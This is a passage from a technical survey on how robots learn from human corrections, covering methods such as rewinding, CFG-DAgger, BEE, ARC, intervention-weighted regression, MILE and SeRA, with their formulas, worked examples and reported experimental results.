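An operator who rewinds a robot looks back for the point where things went wrong, as an annotator reviewing a recording would, but then has to control the robot live to show that a different action works.

Steps 3 and 4 deal with a problem specific to hands. If the operator's hand is open when they take over and the robot's is closed around a marker pen, a sudden switch could make the robot drop the pen. The recording would also begin with the operator's hand moving into position, and the policy would learn those movements as if they were part of the recovery.

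Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on 200 demonstrations of each task and then collected two rounds of 50 corrections. They tested every policy 20 times. On passing a marker from one hand to the other, success rose from 10 to 65 per cent after the first round and to 70 per cent after the second. On all four tasks where they could use the method, policies trained with corrections did better than policies trained on the same number of episodes using only demonstrations. The comparison favours corrections somewhat, because 100 corrected episodes took an estimated 3.9 hours of a person's time, compared with 2.0 hours for 100 demonstrations.

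The fifth task was to turn a marker within one hand. The robot could move its fingers back to an earlier position, but that didn't put the marker back, so the researchers couldn't use rewinding. Rewinding couldn't undo the coffee spill either.

For this task and for passing the marker between hands, the team used reinforcement learning to make small adjustments to the policy's actions. The robot then succeeded in all 20 trials of each task. This training took only about 1.2 hours of a person's time per 100 attempts, since the operator mostly reset the scene and judged the outcome.

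*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a similar procedure called *Rollback*. The operator pauses the robot near a failure and chooses an earlier point, and the robot retraces its actions back to it. The operator then demonstrates a better continuation. The team also keeps the robot's failed attempt, so the recording has two branches that start the same way. On the mug task, both branches would contain steps 1 to 3, followed by the robot's turn over the laptop in one and the operator's route round it in the other. If the team can't restore the scene, the operator gives an ordinary correction, with no failed branch to pair with it.

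### Training on the failed branch too

Human-gated DAgger would use only the operator's branch. Meituan's team also developed *CFG-DAgger*, which trains one policy on both branches and tells it which is which. Human corrections and demonstrations have the label "positive", and the robot's replaced actions have the label "negative". When the robot acts, the policy makes a prediction under each label, and the robot carries out

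action = negative prediction + 1.25 × (positive prediction − negative prediction).

Suppose the negative prediction is a speed of 0.2 and the positive one is 0.6. The robot moves at 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is slightly further from the rejected action than the person went. This could overshoot if 0.6 was exactly right. Rewinding too far is less of a problem, because if the two branches begin with the same harmless movements, the two predictions should be nearly equal there and the formula hardly changes the robot's action.

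The team compared this with Meituan's version of *RECAP*, a method that the company Physical Intelligence used in 2025 to train its robot model π*0.6. RECAP combines demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. It labels some of this behaviour as better than usual and trains the policy to act differently depending on the label.

1. A network learns to estimate from the camera images how close the robot is to success. If attempts last at most 1,000 steps, a moment 200 steps before a success has the target value −0.1, and one 200 steps before a failure has −0.6.
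2. For each stretch of 50 steps, a program calculates the *advantage*, which is the rise in the estimate minus a small charge for the time taken. If the estimate rises from −0.30 to −0.20 and the charge is 0.025, the advantage is 0.075.
3. The program labels a stretch "positive" if its advantage is in roughly the top 30 per cent. It gives every human correction this label, whatever its calculated advantage.
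4. The policy trains on successful attempts, with the words "Advantage: positive" added to the instruction for most of the positive stretches.
5. When the robot acts, engineers add the same words to the instruction. They also exaggerate the difference the words make, much as CFG-DAgger does with its two labels.

RECAP can therefore learn from good behaviour that nobody corrected, which human-gated DAgger leaves out. But it assumes people's corrections are always good, so even a clumsy takeover counts as positive. CFG-DAgger makes the same assumption but doesn't need a network to evaluate the rest of the behaviour.

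In the comparison, the robot had to pick up an Ethernet cable, pass it to its other arm and plug it in. The team trained all the policies on the same 200 demonstrations and 450 Rollback episodes, and tested each one 30 times. CFG-DAgger succeeded in 70 per cent of trials and RECAP in 60 per cent. Human-gated DAgger also did worse than CFG-DAgger after every round of data collection.

The difference between 21 and 18 successes could easily be due to chance. The policies differed more in their scores for partial progress, where 1 means completing all three stages: CFG-DAgger scored 0.90 and RECAP 0.67. CFG-DAgger's failed attempts therefore completed about two stages on average, so they mostly went wrong at the plug. RECAP's averaged only about half a stage, so many of them went wrong when the robot first reached for the cable.

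This is evidence about how to use pairs of branches, but it doesn't show that rewinding produces better data than ordinary takeovers, because all three methods trained on Rollback data. Zhu and colleagues don't show this either, because their main comparison was with extra demonstrations. A direct test would give two groups of operators the same number of hours and let only one group rewind.

### Staying close to people where they are consistent

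People may correct some parts of a movement precisely and others more or less at random. Someone helping a robot plug in a charger might always lower the arm by the same amount but turn the wrist differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in consistency to decide how closely the robot should follow a person's corrections.

Their robot has a vision-language-action model that stays fixed and proposes an action. A smaller network, the *correction model*, predicts how a person would change that proposal. For each joint it predicts both the average change and its standard deviation σ, which is small if people correct that joint consistently. Reinforcement learning then trains another network to adjust the proposal, while trying to keep

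average over joints of (robot's action − predicted human action)² / σ² ≤ 0.3.

Suppose σ is 0.1 for the shoulder and 0.3 for the wrist. If the robot differs from the predicted human action by 0.1 at the shoulder only, the average is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The same difference at the wrist only gives (0 + 0.11) / 2, or about 0.06. The robot can therefore try different wrist movements but has to keep its shoulder close to what a person would do. When Zhao and colleagues measured real corrections to one arm, the most variable joint had about three times the spread of the most consistent one.

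The limit isn't absolute. Training adds a penalty for exceeding it, and raises the penalty in situations where the robot keeps doing so.

The researchers compared BEE with two other methods that keep the original model fixed. RL Token also adjusts the model's proposals through reinforcement learning, but when a person intervenes, it stores their action in place of the proposal. DSRL changes the random noise from which the model generates its actions, and cannot use corrections. Each method had 90 episodes on each real task and 45 on the simulated one. For BEE and RL Token, about 20 of these were human corrections collected in advance. The table gives average success over three rounds of 20 trials.

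| Task | Original model | DSRL | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl on a plate (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

BEE did best on every task, though on the charger and cloth tasks the researchers measured success only in the final, delicate phase. They also had to write their own version of RL Token because there was no public code. With about three times as much data, that version reached 96.7 per cent on the charger task, so part of BEE's advantage there is that it learns faster.

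Ordinary DAgger lowered the robot's success at plugging in the charger from 90 to 63 per cent. The corrections may have been too inconsistent to improve a policy that was already good. The results on the snack packet support this explanation. Success fell considerably when the researchers trained the robot directly on the raw corrections, and also when they applied one limit to all the joints together.

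BEE still needed a lot of help during training, when people controlled 65 per cent of the steps in the cloth task and 12 to 17 per cent in the other real tasks. Operators can also make the same mistake consistently. If an operator always lowers the arm too far, the correction model will confidently predict this and the limit will hold the robot close to the mistake. Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work. It could help if the operators' habits differ, because the spread would then be larger and the limit looser.

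### Exploring in the directions people push

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) relies even less on people to choose the final action. In its method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), human corrections determine when the robot may depart from its original policy and in which directions. Within those limits, a reward for completing the task determines what the robot does.

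The operator uses a handheld controller to add a small adjustment to the robot's own action, rather than taking over completely, and the software records the adjustment separately. The researchers collected 8 to 10 attempts with such corrections for each task.

First, a classifier was trained to recognise the five steps before each correction began. The robot later makes adjustments only when the classifier detects a similar situation. In ten attempts without a person, this classifier switched on every time. A classifier trained on the steps *during* corrections never switched on, probably because the robot alone didn't reach the positions people had moved it into.

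Second, they looked for patterns in how the adjustments moved the arm's seven joints together. If people always turn the elbow half as far as the shoulder, one number can describe both movements. Two such combinations accounted for at least 96 per cent of the squared size of the corrections in two of the tasks, and three accounted for 97 per cent in the other. The robot therefore had to explore only two or three directions instead of seven.

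In each practice attempt, the robot chose one of these directions and whether to push forwards or backwards along it, then added that same push whenever the classifier was on. Reinforcement learning trained a network on the results to choose the adjustment. The table shows successes in 12 trials on a real robot.

| Task | Original policy | Imitating the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
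| Putting a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All tasks | 33.3% | 30.6% | 75.0% |

With 12 trials per task, the result for any one task is uncertain, but ARC improved on the original policy in all three. Imitation did worse than making no correction on tray stacking, the task that required the most precision.

The imitating robot could adjust all seven joints freely, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from the restricted directions. Singh and colleagues also trained an imitating version restricted to the same directions as ARC. Its adjustments were typically more than three times as large as ARC's, and along the main direction they usually went the opposite way. But the researchers compared only the adjustments, not task completion rates.

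BEE and ARC use the same kind of evidence differently. BEE keeps the robot near the action it expects from a person, while ARC lets the robot move the opposite way along the same line, which helps if people choose the right joints but misjudge the movement. Both need a reward that correctly identifies success. That is easy to supply in most of these tasks, because success is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the charger is in the socket. It would be harder for a preference such as keeping coffee away from laptops.

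### When the correction contains the robot's own action

An operator who nudges a robot shares control with it. In *blended control*, the robot carries out

action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × person's action,

where α is the person's share of control. With α = 1 this is a takeover. Suppose the robot would move at 0.2, the person wants 0.6 and α is 0.3. The robot then moves at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the log contains only this result, behavioural cloning will train the robot to move at 0.32, although nobody wanted that speed.

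Engineers can avoid this by recording the person's input separately, as Singh and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues also recorded the operator's own commands during the two seconds when the robot's fingers were shifting to match them.

In a blended log, one person's correction also depends on what earlier users taught the robot. If an earlier user had taught it to move at 0.4, the same nudge would have produced 0.46 instead of 0.32. This matters if the earlier user later withdraws consent or turns out to have taught the robot something harmful.

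Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested whether engineers can remove one person's influence on a robot that several people have corrected. They simulated a robot that delivers objects and an arm that places them on a shelf. Three scripted users with different preferences took turns correcting each robot over 12 sessions. The aim was to produce the robot that would have existed if one user had never taken part. They could create that robot for comparison by rerunning the simulation without that user, which is impossible with real people.

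They compared two main ways of removing a user:

- *Retraining* deletes the user's corrections and trains the original policy once on all the others, mixed together.
- *Replay* repeats the training sessions in their original order but skips the user's sessions.

With takeovers, replay produced robots that differed from the target no more than two training runs differ from each other by chance. Retraining produced a noticeably different robot, mainly because it mixed the data and lost the order of the sessions, which matters because the most recent sessions affect a policy especially strongly. On the delivery task, retraining missed the target by the same amount even when Pathak and Krishna arranged the simulation so that no user's corrections depended on another's.

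With nudges at α = 0.3, replay left the robots 1.5 to 1.7 times as far from the target as chance would explain, and they kept too many of the removed user's habits. No other method tested reached the target either. In one test, the researchers replaced every blended action using the remaining users' true preferences, which engineers wouldn't normally know. This removed about half of the leftover habits at low values of α, but the robot's actions overall were hardly closer to the target. The removed user had also changed which situations the others saw and corrected, so the log has no corrections for situations that never arose.

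A simpler response is to ignore the person's future corrections and let the others correct the robot. Pathak and Krishna tried this with a harmful user whose preferences included a route that all the others disliked. At first, the robot took that route 66 percentage points more often than it would have without the user. After eight more rounds of takeovers by the others, the difference was still 10 points, because each round of training reused some of the old corrections. When the researchers also deleted the harmful user's corrections from the stored data, the difference fell to 1 point.

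The same log was less useful for identifying what each user had taught the robot. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replaying the log without each user in turn identified the harmful one in 85 to 95 per cent of runs. With six users who had random preferences, the same method produced a ranking of their influence that was only weakly related to the true ranking and no better than counting each user's relevant corrections.

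The users in these experiments were perfectly consistent programs and the policies were small networks, so the figures may not apply to real robots. The problem with blended actions doesn't depend on either simplification, and could also affect recorded behaviour. A replacement action from an annotator resembles a takeover, because it contains none of the agent's own action. The "more" and "less" labels in COACH start from the agent's action, so they can preserve part of what earlier users taught it. Engineers who store the advice itself, along with the order of the training updates and the random seeds, have a better chance of removing someone's influence later. After removing it, they also have to delete that person's entries from the log and any saved copies of the policy that learned from them.

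## Learning from the timing of corrections and from uncorrected behaviour

People correct only a small part of what an agent does. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm four tasks and corrected between 14 and 21 per cent of its steps. Human-gated DAgger discards the uncorrected steps, which wastes data if they were good. A method that imitates the uncorrected steps instead will teach the robot to repeat any mistakes they contain.

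### What it means when nobody steps in

Suppose an operator watches the arm carry the mug and takes over at step 6. Several things could explain why the operator didn't intervene earlier.

- At step 1, the operator thought the arm was doing the right thing.
- At step 2, the operator noticed the small slip but didn't think it was worth correcting.
- At step 4, the operator was looking elsewhere when the arm turned towards the laptop.
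- At step 5, the operator had seen the turn and was waiting to see whether the arm would turn back.

The log looks the same in all four cases. In recorded behaviour, a step may also go uncorrected because nobody watched that part of the recording, as with most of the Boxing play in the ICoPro experiments. Engineers can easily remove this last ambiguity by logging which steps each annotator watched.

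How people regard the robot also affects when they correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised an arm that placed 64 shapes into coloured holes. The arm was set to succeed in 75 per cent of its attempts for half the people and 25 per cent for the other half. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poor robot and to give the good one corrections it didn't need, although the researchers had expected them to trust the good robot too much and miss its mistakes. An uncorrected step may therefore be the weakest sign of approval early in training, when the robot makes the most mistakes.

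*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections that 120 people made in a similar task, and found that many came very late in the robot's movement. Waiting was reasonable in that task because a person could still move the shape to the right hole at the last moment. Someone supervising a robot carrying a full mug of coffee might step in sooner.

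### How long people take to react

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, found that their operator took an average of 2 seconds to react to a robot arm's undesired behaviour, during which the arm carried out about 15 actions. That delay is much longer than the 0.2 seconds MacGlashan and colleagues assumed for live praise and criticism, perhaps because an operator has to decide that the robot won't recover and then take hold of the controls.

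If engineers treat every uncorrected step as good, they will label those 15 actions as good although they led to the takeover. They can instead exclude a fixed period before each takeover, but reaction times vary. If the period is 2 seconds, an operator who takes 3 seconds to react leaves about seven bad actions in the data, and for one who takes 1 second, about seven good actions are excluded. Operators who rewind the robot avoid this problem by choosing the moment themselves.

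Mathematical models of takeovers often leave out the operator's reaction delay. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats a takeover as an emergency stop whose probability depends only on the current situation and the robot's action. The paper uses this model for its theory, but its experiments also include operators who react late.

### Giving uncorrected steps a weight

In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues proposed keeping the robot's own steps in the training data. They argued that a policy trained without them can change greatly between rounds and make new mistakes where it used to do well. Their method, *intervention-weighted regression* (IWR), draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from the robot's own steps. If a log holds 900 robot steps and 100 takeover steps, each takeover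 step therefore counts nine times as much as each robot step.

Operators watched a simulated arm in a web browser and took control by moving a smartphone. In one task the arm had to put a rod through a ring, and in another it had to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. The table shows success rates after three rounds of takeovers or, for demonstrations, after an equal amount of extra human data.

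| Training data | Rod and ring | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers only (human-gated DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and the robot's steps, unweighted | 74.7% | Not tested |
| Takeovers and the robot's steps, weighted (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The robot's own steps helped only when takeovers had extra weight. IWR did almost as well when Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on data collected with human-gated DAgger, reaching 87.3 and 85.6 per cent. So most of its advantage came from how it used the data rather than from better corrections.

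IWR assumes that the operator corrects whatever goes wrong. Chisari and colleagues pointed out that untrained people can't always do this, and that some mistakes, such as pushing an object off the table, leave nothing to correct. In their method, CEILing, each step has a weight q in the training loss

loss = −q × log(probability the policy gives to the recorded action).

An uncorrected step starts with q = 1. If the teacher presses a button, q becomes 0 for all following steps until the teacher presses it again. If the arm has spilled the coffee, for example, the teacher can exclude the rest of the attempt without taking over. A corrected step gets the same extra weight as in IWR.

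Across the four simulated tasks, CEILing succeeded in 92 per cent of tests on average, IWR in 85 per cent and human-gated DAgger in 73 per cent. Teachers used the button on only 1 to 7 per cent of steps. Results varied widely between teachers, so the difference between CEILing and IWR is uncertain. The less skilled teachers seemed to benefit most from the button. The button doesn't correct for reaction delay, because the steps between the mistake and the button press still have a weight of 1.

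Sirius, a system by Liu and colleagues, addresses the delay by giving zero weight to the 15 steps before each takeover. It divides the data into demonstrations, takeovers, the steps just before takeovers and the robot's other steps, and weights each group as DexHiL does, by dividing its desired share by its actual share. The desired share is again one half for takeovers, but zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps make up the rest. If the data are 20 per cent demonstrations, 10 per cent takeovers, 10 per cent steps just before takeovers and 60 per cent other steps, the weights are 1 for demonstrations, 5 for takeovers, 0 for the steps just before them and 0.5 for the others.

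Sirius did better than IWR on two simulated and two real tasks. Treating the steps before takeovers like any other robot steps lowered its success in simulation. Liu and colleagues also tested which recordings to delete when storage was limited to 500 recordings. Deleting those with the fewest takeovers worked at least as well as keeping everything, even though one task had produced more than 3,000. This suggests that recordings with few or no corrections added little to what the policy had already learned. Only one operator supervised each task, so the 15-step period might not suit other people.

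### Treating uncorrected steps as good enough

All three weighting schemes train the robot to copy uncorrected actions, including the slip at step 2. Expert Intervention Learning, the method Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Learning from Interventions*, makes the weaker assumption that an uncorrected action was good enough for the person to leave alone, but not necessarily the best one.

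The robot learns a cost for each action in each situation and chooses the action with the lowest cost. (Low numbers are good here, unlike with Q-values.) The longer version of the paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), sets out three rules for these costs:

- The cost of an uncorrected step must be at or below a threshold, which the researchers set to 0.
- The cost of a step shortly before a takeover must be above the threshold.
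- The person's action during a takeover must cost less than any other action in that situation.

Engineers can also apply the second rule to the first moments of the takeover. When the operator takes control above the laptop, backing away is the best action available, but the arm shouldn't be there. A cost of 0.5 for backing away and 0.9 for carrying on would satisfy both rules.

Training penalises each broken rule by the size of the error. If the slip at step 2 has a cost of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3, and it disappears once the cost falls to 0. The robot can then favour a smoother movement with a lower cost. IWR would still train the robot to imitate the slip.

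In tests on simulated and real driving, the robot learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about a minute of human control. But the method assumes that people take over as soon as the robot's behaviour stops being good enough, and the studies of waiting and withheld corrections suggest that they often don't. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) uses the method's way of labelling bad moments but not this type of learning, because this type of learning works well only when the expert intervenes consistently.

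### Weighing the benefit of a takeover against the effort

Whether people step in also depends on how much is at stake and how much effort it takes to do so. In the simulations for *RLIF* (2023), an operator takes over with a fixed probability whenever their action is better than the robot's by more than a set amount. The robot receives a negative reward at each takeover and zero otherwise. Reinforcement learning can then spread the penalty back to the steps that led to the takeover, so engineers don't have to decide how many steps to penalize.

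Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, added what the person expects the robot to do. An operator usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the model gives the probability of a takeover as

Φ(Q(person's action) − expected Q of the robot's action − c),

where c is the effort of taking over and the expectation is the person's own. Φ converts the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50 per cent.

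Suppose the operator would choose an action worth 10 points, and c is 2. If they expect the robot's action to be worth 9, the probability of a takeover is Φ(−1), or 16 per cent. If they expect it to be worth 6, the probability is Φ(2), or 98 per cent. But if the operator first has to put something down and pick up the controller, c might be 5, and the probability of a takeover for the action worth 6 falls to 16 per cent. An uncorrected step is therefore weaker evidence about the robot's behaviour when taking over is harder.

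The Q-values are unknown, so MILE trains two networks. One is the robot's policy, which learns to act as the person would, and the other predicts what the person expects the robot to do. MILE adjusts both so that the formula predicts the takeovers in the log, and it also trains the policy to imitate the person's actions. An uncorrected step brings the two networks' outputs closer together, because the person apparently saw little to gain from acting differently.

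MILE reached 80 per cent success at putting an octagonal block through a matching hole with a real robot arm, after four rounds of three attempts each. Human-gated DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little with the same number of attempts. MILE also did best or joint best in simulation, but the simulated operators used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, which gave it an advantage.

In a more direct test with ten people, the formula predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. However, the formula assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do, and the researchers had shown each person three of its attempts beforehand. It also uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

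### Inferring the goal from the timing

Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of a correction helps a robot work out what the person wants. They trained a network to predict when people would step in, using seven measures of the robot's movement, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. The robot can then use the network to infer the person's goal from when they step in. Suppose red and green are equally likely to be the right hole, and someone takes hold of the robot halfway to the blue one. If people step in at that point in 30 per cent of cases when the right hole is red, and in 10 per cent when it is green, then red is now three times as likely as green.

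Adding the correction's timing to the position and direction of the person's first movement improved estimates of the goal if the correction began within the first 90 per cent of the robot's path. When the researchers included later corrections, timing made the estimates worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the right hole. Timing is therefore most useful to a robot that has to respond while the person is still moving it. An annotator's finished replacement path already shows where the movement should end.

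The network predicted corrections better when it used all seven measures than when it used only path efficiency. Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to the history of a movement as well as to the current situation. But both versions of the network received the history, so this comparison mainly shows that people care about more than efficiency.

### Preference pairs from the run-up to a correction

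Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used the same recordings to study the moments before people corrected the robot. They kept the 876 corrections, about a quarter of the total, that began in the first 90 per cent of the robot's planned movement, and tested two hypotheses about the moments before them.

The first hypothesis is that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they step in. If the operator takes over at step 6 of the mug recording, each step from 1 to 5 is better than the one after it, which gives five preference pairs. The second hypothesis is that the behaviour seems to the person to improve up to a peak and then get worse. With a peak at step 3, step 2 is better than step 1 and step 3 is better than step 2, and the other three pairs stay the same. Nobody records where the peak was, so the program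 alternates between estimating its position and training on the resulting pairs.

Wang and Fitzgerald also formed pairs from the correction itself, by pairing the person's path with the rest of the path the robot had planned. They paired the two paths as a whole and at 30 matching points along them. A network then learned to give the preferred side of each pair a higher value.

To infer the goal, the program describes the robot's movement relative to each possible goal and checks how well the learned values fit the expected pattern. For example, if the mug belongs on the left-hand shelf, a movement to the right should look steadily worse. The researchers also trained a second network to predict from recent values how many seconds would pass before the person stepped in. The table gives the errors from the tests they used to choose their settings. An error of 0 is perfect in both columns.

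| Source of the preference pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Run-up, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Run-up, peak then drop | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |
| Correction, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Correction, 30 matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |

The correction was most useful for inferring the goal, provided the program compared the paths point by point, and the run-up to the correction was most useful for predicting when the person would step in. In the final tests, combining the steady-decline pairs with the point-by-point pairs worked about as well on each task as the better of the two alone. The combination clearly outperformed a version of MILE adapted to the same data, and worked about as well for people whose corrections it hadn't trained on.

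Steady decline did better than peak then drop, although it doesn't fit the mug recording, where the first three steps were fine. The task may explain the better result, because the arm was sometimes heading for a hole of the wrong colour from the start, so its behaviour could look worse with every step.

Forecasts became less accurate for five of the six methods when the researchers shuffled the order of the past values. This is better evidence that the history of a movement matters than the earlier comparison was. But every recording in these tests contained a correction, so the network only had to predict when the person would step in, not whether. It also had access to the true goal when making its forecasts. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't train a policy on the learned values, so we don't yet know whether those values would make a robot behave better.

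### Relabelling old behaviour with newer policies

Another approach keeps the situations from uncorrected behaviour but replaces the robot's actions. Li and colleagues do this in *Old Experience, New Lessons* with SeRA (Set-valued Relabeling of Autonomous experience). Later versions of the policy have learned from more corrections, so they may produce the actions the robot should have taken in situations where nobody helped it.

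1. The program stores the situations the robot met and the actions it took without help.
2. After each round of training, the newest policy predicts what it would do in those situations. Its prediction is the *relabel*.
3. The program compares the predictions of all the versions trained since the recording, and needs at least ten. It keeps a relabel only if they vary little. If they disagree about one action in a chunk, the program also drops the relabels for the rest of that chunk.
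4. The policy trains towards a range of actions around each relabel, as CLIC does with human corrections. The range reaches as far as the robot's original action.
5. If a person corrected only the start of a chunk, the program keeps their actions and adds any accepted relabels after them.

Suppose the arm originally moved at a speed of 0.2 and the later versions all predict between 0.58 and 0.62. If the newest version predicts 0.6, the accepted range runs from 0.2 to 1.0. If the predictions had been scattered between 0.2 and 0.9, the program would have learned nothing from that step. ICoPro also generates labels for steps that nobody reviewed, but it uses a single frozen copy of the network.

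Li and colleagues compared SeRA with several other ways of using uncorrected steps, starting from their earlier set-supervised policy. A program acted as the teacher in five simulated tasks. In one set of tests, each method collected its own data, and in the other, all the methods trained on the same recordings. The table shows success rates averaged over the five tasks.

| Use of uncorrected steps | Own data | Same data |
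|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Imitate all of them (IWR) | 70% | 80% |
| Leave out those just before takeovers (Sirius) | 71% | 80% |
| Imitate only those from successful attempts (based on CEILing) | 83% | 89% |
| Imitate the relabels exactly | 79% | 55% |
| Keep partly corrected chunks, without relabels | 92% | 95% |
| SeRA | 95% | 97% |

Imitating the robot's own steps made the policy worse on average, although it had clearly helped in the 2020 experiments. The amount of data may explain the difference. Mandlekar and colleagues started from 30 demonstrations and collected three rounds of takeovers, so the robot's steps gave a poorly trained policy some stability. The newer policies trained for hundreds of rounds and needed this less. The simulated teacher also let many mediocre actions pass, because it stepped in only when the robot's action was far enough from its own. The version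 of CEILing in the table had no teacher pressing a button, so it does not fully test that method.

When a real robot had to pick two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl, SeRA succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 40 per cent for the policy that used no uncorrected steps. Both policies were trained for 14 hours with the same human feedback. A policy that kept the partly corrected chunks but used no relabels succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, so the relabels account for about half of the gain. With 20 trials, the difference between 60 and 80 per cent could be due to chance.

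In simulation, using the relabels without checking for agreement cut success on one task from 96 to 31 per cent. But the versions can agree on a wrong relabel, because they come from the same training run and learn from much the same corrections. If nobody ever corrected the arm for carrying coffee over a laptop, every version may produce that action. It then becomes a training target, which makes the next version even more likely to repeat it. Li and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, and use ranges instead of exact targets to reduce it.

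However, the range gives little protection against a mistake that has never changed. Its size depends on the distance between the relabel and the original action, so if every version still predicts the original speed of 0.2, the range shrinks to the single value 0.2. Li and colleagues suggest asking people for more help where the versions disagree. This wouldn't uncover mistakes that all the versions share, so people would also have to review some steps on which the versions agree.
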